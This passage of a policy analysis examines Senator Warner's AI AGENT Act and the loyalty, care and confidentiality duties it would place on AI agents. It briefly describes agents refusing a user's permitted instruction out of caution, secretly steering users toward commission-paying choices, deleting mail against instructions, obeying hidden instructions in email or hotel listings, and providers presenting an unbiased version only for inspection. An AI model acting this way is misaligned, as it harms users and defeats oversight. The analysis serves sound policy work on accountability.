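Warner's office published a draft of the bill for comment on June 29, 2026. He introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051, with no other sponsor listed, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to the U.S. Senate's record of the bill (2026). Some sources suggest he had not introduced it; Genasci Smith and colleagues, for example, still called it a discussion draft in August.

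The committee does not appear to have voted on it since. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on October 1 that an objection had blocked a Warner bill on AI safety, but that may have been a different bill from the same package. S. 5051 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The wording discussed below comes from the June draft. The version that Warner introduced has the same main parts, according to the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

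### How do the duties compare with a human assistant's?

The draft covers a "custodial user agent", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform for them. Section 3(g) lists the agent's duties.

| Subject | AI AGENT Act draft | Human assistant under the Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | No benefit to the AI agent at the user's expense | No secret benefit from the job, even if the employer loses nothing (§8.02) |
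| Private information | Use only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never for advertising, profiling, sale or another secondary commercial purpose | No use for the assistant's own purposes or an outsider's (§8.05) |
| Care | The care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a like position | The care normal for similar assistants, and more from one with special skill (§8.08) |
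| Instructions | Follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and avoid any reasonably foreseeable harm | Stay within the authority given and obey lawful instructions (§8.09) |
| Keeping the user informed | Real-time records of actions, available on request | Volunteer important facts, including mistakes (§8.11), and account for money and property (§8.12) |
| Passing on the work | Only with the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation, and only to someone with the same duties | Only with authority to appoint a subagent, for whom the legal agent is responsible (§3.15) |
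| Waiver | None, even with the user's consent | Informed consent to specific conduct (§8.06) |

The draft is weaker than agency law on conflicts of interest. Under the draft, an AI agent, unlike a human assistant, might be able to take a secret commission on the cheapest available fare, because the user would be no worse off. Warner's office seems to intend this, since its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* accepts affiliate links as a possible source of income as long as the AI agent doesn't put its own interests above the consumer's. But a user who never sees the other fares can't tell whether the commission affected the choice. Agency law avoids this problem by banning the secret payment.

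The draft is stricter than agency law about private mail. Training a general-purpose model on that mail would probably count as a secondary commercial purpose, which the user couldn't agree to even on a clear consent screen. A student with an inbox full of advertisements couldn't trade access to it for a free AI agent. This is a real drawback, but other people wrote most of what is in a mailbox, and the user can't consent for them.

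The ban on waivers causes more trouble when combined with the duty to avoid foreseeable harm. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to send an angry resignation letter. Sending it could cause the user foreseeable harm, but refusing would go against the user's directions. A human assistant could ask for confirmation and then send it. Unless the rules allowed AI agents to do the same, providers would have another reason to train them to refuse.

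The standard of care resembles the one American company law long used for directors. Because it compares the software with a person, it could help a user whose AI agent obeys hidden instructions. An ordinarily prudent person wouldn't obey a line in an email telling them to forward a clinic letter to a stranger. An AI agent that did so would arguably fall short of the standard, even if no company yet knew how to stop every such attack.

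The draft has no equivalent of the duty to disclose mistakes. If an AI agent sent a diagnosis to the wrong person, it would have to keep a record of it, but section 3(g) wouldn't require anyone to tell the user.

The rule on passing on work could apply even when an AI agent merely runs on another company's model, as many small companies' agents do. If using that model counts as transferring the user's authority to another company's AI system, the user would have to authorise it expressly and the model developer would owe the same duties as the provider. OpenAI and Meta run their own models, so the rule would affect them mainly when dots or Muse handed work to someone else's software.

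### Registration, certification and enforcement

Providers would have to register with the FTC before their AI agents could use the interfaces that platforms must maintain for them. The FTC could let providers vouch for their own compliance at first. The FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. The draft doesn't clearly make providers wait for the result, so a dishonest provider might have access to people's accounts for six months before anyone checked.

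Certification bodies would publish their own standards, at least as strict as section 3(g), and assess AI agents periodically. A certificate would create a presumption that the AI agent complied, which the FTC could rebut with evidence. No single provider or platform could own a certification body or supply most of its revenue. But a certification body could still get all its revenue from the industry it assesses, for example a third from each of three providers.

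The 50-million threshold applies to the platform an AI agent visits, not to the agent's provider. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. A start-up with 200 customers would therefore owe the duties if its AI agent shopped on Amazon.

In return, platforms would have to admit registered AI agents on fair terms. They could charge reasonable fees for heavy use. They could also refuse access for security reasons, but would have to report the refusal to the FTC and give the agent's provider 14 days to fix the problem. Amazon could no longer block a registered AI agent just because it competed with Amazon's own.

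The FTC would enforce the Act as it enforces its own consumer protection rules. It could remove a provider from the register or seek fines, and each affected user would count as a separate violation. Fines for knowingly breaking an FTC rule can exceed $50,000 per violation, so mining a million inboxes would be a serious financial risk even for Meta. The FTC can also ask a court to order refunds or damages for consumers.

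### Would the bill cover an AI agent that only reads mail?

Senator Warner's draft bill would probably cover email held by a large host such as Gmail. Its definition of an online provider includes communications services, its data rules cover anything the AI agent accesses for the user, and it tells NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify protocols for online messaging. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the bill as focused only on commerce, which might leave out private letters, but these provisions suggest a wider scope. A provider could still argue that people with free accounts aren't "customers or subscribers", and mail on a university's own server would fall below the bill's size threshold.

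An AI agent that reads a phone's notifications or captures its screen may never deal with an online platform in the sense the draft requires, so the draft's duties may not apply to it. But if the same agent also shops on Amazon, it becomes a custodial user agent, and its duties then seem to extend to the text messages the user lets it read.

The definition leaves a bigger gap over how software gets access. It covers only software that the user has authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address AI agents that control the user's browser and act as the user. Read literally, the definition would let a provider escape the duties by taking broader and less transparent access. It would be better to apply the duties to any provider whose software gains access, by whatever method.

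### Who would answer for a breach?

Section 3(g) of Senator Warner's draft places the main duties on the software. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes the prohibitions as binding both the AI agent and its provider, but the draft's list begins "A custodial user agent" and gives the provider a separate, lighter duty. The software may not "benefit" at the user's expense, but software cannot own money, so any commission goes to the provider. The FTC would presumably treat the provider's benefit as the software's, but Congress could avoid the question by naming the provider.

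The provider itself must maintain "reasonable measures" to keep its AI agents compliant. The agents' violations count as the provider's own, for deregistration and enforcement, if they form a "pattern or practice". US civil rights law uses the same phrase, and the Supreme Court has held there that isolated or accidental acts aren't enough. If the provider had reasonable measures in place, the only party at fault for a single leaked clinic letter might therefore be software that can't pay. By contrast, a concierge firm is responsible to its client for a single breach by the assistant it sends.

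This test may be less of an obstacle for software than for people, because one model serves every user. A fault that affects one mailbox in 10,000 would affect 100 of a million users, and the FTC could reasonably call that a pattern, but it would first have to link 100 complaints from unconnected users. The draft is also inconsistent, because a separate clause seems to let the FTC deregister a provider after a single violation.

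People who run an AI agent for themselves also count as providers. Summer Yue would have had to register with the federal government before OpenClaw could use Gmail's new interface. She would then have been both provider and user, so the responsibility for protecting her from OpenClaw would have been her own.

Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. Another bill in Warner's package expressly lets survivors of AI-generated child sexual abuse material sue, so a court probably wouldn't treat the absence of such a right here as an oversight. State law might still let some users sue, because the draft overrides only inconsistent state laws. California's unfair competition law, for instance, lets people who have lost money or property sue over business practices that break other laws.

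The bill would most help users whose inboxes were mined, since it bans the practice outright and the fines grow with the number of users. It would do less for someone whose AI agent had followed a hidden instruction or deleted mail without approval. Either could be a violation, but the user would depend on the FTC to pursue the case and seek compensation.

### A duty on companies

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that train and offer AI agents, not on the software. They propose four obligations:

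- Companies must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the AI agent's decisions, such as referral fees.
- They must not let it steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They may use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else, such as advertising or model training.
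- They must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive fields such as financial services.

The first obligation adds some of the candour that Warner's draft lacks. The third is closer to §8.06 than Warner's total ban is. It would therefore accommodate the student who wants a free product, but it would also bring back arguments about what counts as informed consent.

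A statute would be clearer than existing agency law, as Genasci Smith and colleagues argue, and it would spare users years of litigation over whether the provider had agreed to act for them. They also think existing law is unlikely to impose loyalty duties, because it requires the principal to control the legal agent's actions directly. They overstate that requirement, since control of the task is usually enough.

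They limit the duty in two ways. The first limit is by function, so a company owes loyalty only when its AI agent acts with a user's authority and within the job the user has delegated. They borrow this from the 1974 federal law on workplace pensions and benefits, which makes people fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. Meta would owe loyalty when Muse handled someone's mail, but not when Facebook chose what to show the same person.

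The other limit is by sector, with the duty starting in fields that already have strict rules, such as healthcare and finance. This would suit email poorly, because a letter from an oncologist is just as private in Gmail as in the hospital's files, but a company that sorts mail isn't a healthcare company. The limit by function would keep the duty narrow enough without excluding most people who let an AI agent read their mail.

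They don't expect private lawsuits to be enough, even if Congress allowed them, so they would also make companies report serious incidents to the FTC, including an AI agent deleting a user's emails against instructions. Their doubts are a good reason to add public enforcement, but not to leave out private claims. Someone like Yue, who knew at once what had happened, would still want compensation, and her lawyers could demand documents that the FTC might never request.

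Genasci Smith and colleagues also found a gap in Warner's draft. It directs NIST to find or write standards for proving what a user has authorised an AI agent to do, but it doesn't require providers to use them. At the moment, an AI agent often presents the user's credentials, so a bank can't tell the agent from the user or refuse a request that goes beyond what the user authorised. Their proposal would make compliance with NIST's standard a condition of registration.

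### Could the duties work in practice?

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone can yet audit AI agents well enough to enforce Warner's bill. Enforcers would need reliable records of what an agent did and why, but models' explanations of their own reasoning aren't dependable. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. She thinks these problems don't rule out the bill, because government could push the industry to develop better auditing.

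The draft asks only for records of actions, which are much easier to keep than records of reasons. A log could show that an AI agent had deleted 300 messages without approval. It would be less useful for proving disloyalty, since a record of a $300 hotel booking doesn't show why the agent passed over a similar room for $200. Requiring the agent to record the main options it saw would help, even if nobody could explain how the model chose between them.

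Goodman also points out that it is hard to know what a user wants. People care about price and quality, but also about status, ethics and appearance, and an honest mistake about their preferences may look just like favouritism. If the AI agent picks the $300 hotel, the provider can say the user seemed to like nice lobbies. This is a strong argument against Warner's tolerance of affiliate links, because without a commission there would be much less reason to suspect the choice.

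Her political objection is that the FTC has become less independent. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire FTC commissioners. An administration could use the register to punish a provider it disliked or go easy on one it favoured. Letting users or state attorneys general sue would make enforcement less dependent on whoever controls the FTC.

Davis Wright Tremaine mainly objects that the draft bill doesn't allocate losses. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the AI agent books one that costs far more than expected, the bill doesn't settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider pays. The bill does set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes by AI agents, but the group covers only harm to businesses and the government.

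The firm also expects sellers to start advertising to AI agents, and thinks it may be difficult to distinguish persuasion from interference. A hotel that describes itself as "ideal for families" is advertising, and one that hides instructions for AI agents to ignore its rivals is attacking the agents, but many cases will fall in between. Forcing platforms to admit more AI agents might also give attackers more ways in.

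Finally, the firm warns that the duties could strain businesses that depend on targeted advertising and push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. This would seriously disrupt a company like Meta. It is also one of the bill's main attractions for people who want to keep their mail private, though those who can't afford a subscription might lose access to a good AI agent.

### Could a provider simply promise to be loyal?

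A provider can accept the duties by contract without waiting for Congress. Greenwood has published a model contract and a file in which users record what they authorise.

The contract makes the provider responsible for carrying out the task, being loyal, taking care, following instructions and disclosing conflicts. It also covers confidentiality, bars unauthorised training on the user's data and divides liability between the user and the provider. The authorisation file sets spending limits, approved shops, exclusions and how much the AI agent may do without asking. It can set much more detailed limits than a Gmail token, which can allow the agent to send email but can't include a rule such as "never write to my employer about my health".

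Greenwood wants each duty to match behaviour that someone can check. In one of his tests, a user asks for a 55-inch television under $800, and the AI agent has a deal that pays a 3% commission on certain sales. To pass, the agent must either recommend the best television on its merits and disclose the deal, or exclude the televisions that pay commission and explain why. Agency law would also require the user's consent to the commission, so this duty of loyalty is slightly weaker than a human assistant's.

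A company can accept duties of loyalty by contract even if it builds its AI agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose consumer terms accept no such duties. But it can't keep a user's mail confidential if the model developer is free to train on it, so it would need business terms that rule out training.

The remedies matter as much as the duties. A provider could promise loyalty and still keep a $240 limit on liability and a clause requiring arbitration. Contract damages usually cover the customer's loss, not the provider's profit, so a user might prove that the provider took a secret commission and still recover nothing. A contract that came close to agency law would make the provider hand over such profits, exempt disloyalty from the liability limit, and let the user go straight to court to stop a leak. It would also prevent the provider from withdrawing its promises for mail it had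 already received.

### Why would a provider sign?

Law firms already get similar promises from their software suppliers, and Greenwood thinks other customers would pay for them too. He also argues that a provider that tries to deny any agency relationship risks having a court later find a broad one that the company hadn't planned for. A contract with defined duties is easier to insure and price. But signing one might make a court more likely to find an agency relationship and add the rest of the Restatement's duties. Defining the job carefully would reduce that risk but not remove it.

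Wiretap law gives providers another reason to promise loyalty. A provider that promised not to use people's conversations for its own purposes, and built its systems to keep that promise, would have a better defence against claims like the one over Domino's phone orders. If Warner's bill passed, a provider would also have to accept the bill's duties to get guaranteed access to the largest platforms.

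These reasons will appeal most to companies that earn their money from subscriptions. Companies that rely on advertising would give up much more, so voluntary contracts would probably cover paying customers first and leave many users of free products without a duty of loyalty.

A trusted label might persuade more companies to sign up to fiduciary duties. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop held with the GliaNet Alliance, which runs a pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries. The participants discussed a "Loyal Agent" mark, which Consumer Reports, a new professional association or a movement like the one behind B Corp certification might award. The project was still at an early stage, and the next steps included writing a handbook of fiduciary duties and researching which marks consumers find useful.

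The participants disagreed about whether loyalty should mean only avoiding harm or actively advancing the user's interests. Some wanted three levels of certification and others a simple pass or fail. Levels would suit a duty such as care, where one product can reasonably be better than another, but would work badly for secret commissions, because few people would know what the lowest level of loyalty certification meant.

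Consumer Reports supports loyalty duties for AI agents, but Greenwood points out that its own user agreement denies any fiduciary relationship with its users. Although the agreement isn't for an AI agent, it shows how routine these denials are.

### How would a user detect a breach?

Users can check the mail host's records to see what the AI agent sent and deleted. A weekly list of every outside address that received something from the mailbox would reveal many leaks without making the user read a full log.

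Hidden favouritism is very hard to detect from one account, but a certifier could look for it across thousands. It could set up test mailboxes that differed in only one detail, such as a letter about an illness, and compare the recommendations and advertisements each received. Greenwood's tests are a step in this direction, though he says they don't certify any product as loyal. A certifier would have to test the live product repeatedly and without warning, because a provider could otherwise prepare an unbiased version for the inspection.

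An auditor could also check who pays the provider. If a hotel chain pays it for bookings, the payments should appear in the provider's accounts, where an accountant can find them without understanding how the model works. A provider with no such income would have less reason to steer its users, so this kind of audit avoids part of Goodman's problem. It works less well when a company favours its own products, as Amazon might, because no outsider pays it to do so.

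Mining user data on the provider's own servers would be the hardest breach to find. The user would need someone with the right to inspect the training data and advertising systems, or an employee willing to report it. A contract can give an independent auditor that right, and the FTC can demand documents when it investigates. An ordinary user with a $20 subscription can't negotiate an audit or demand those documents alone, so a promise of confidentiality should specify the auditor and how often it will inspect, and commit the provider to publishing the results.
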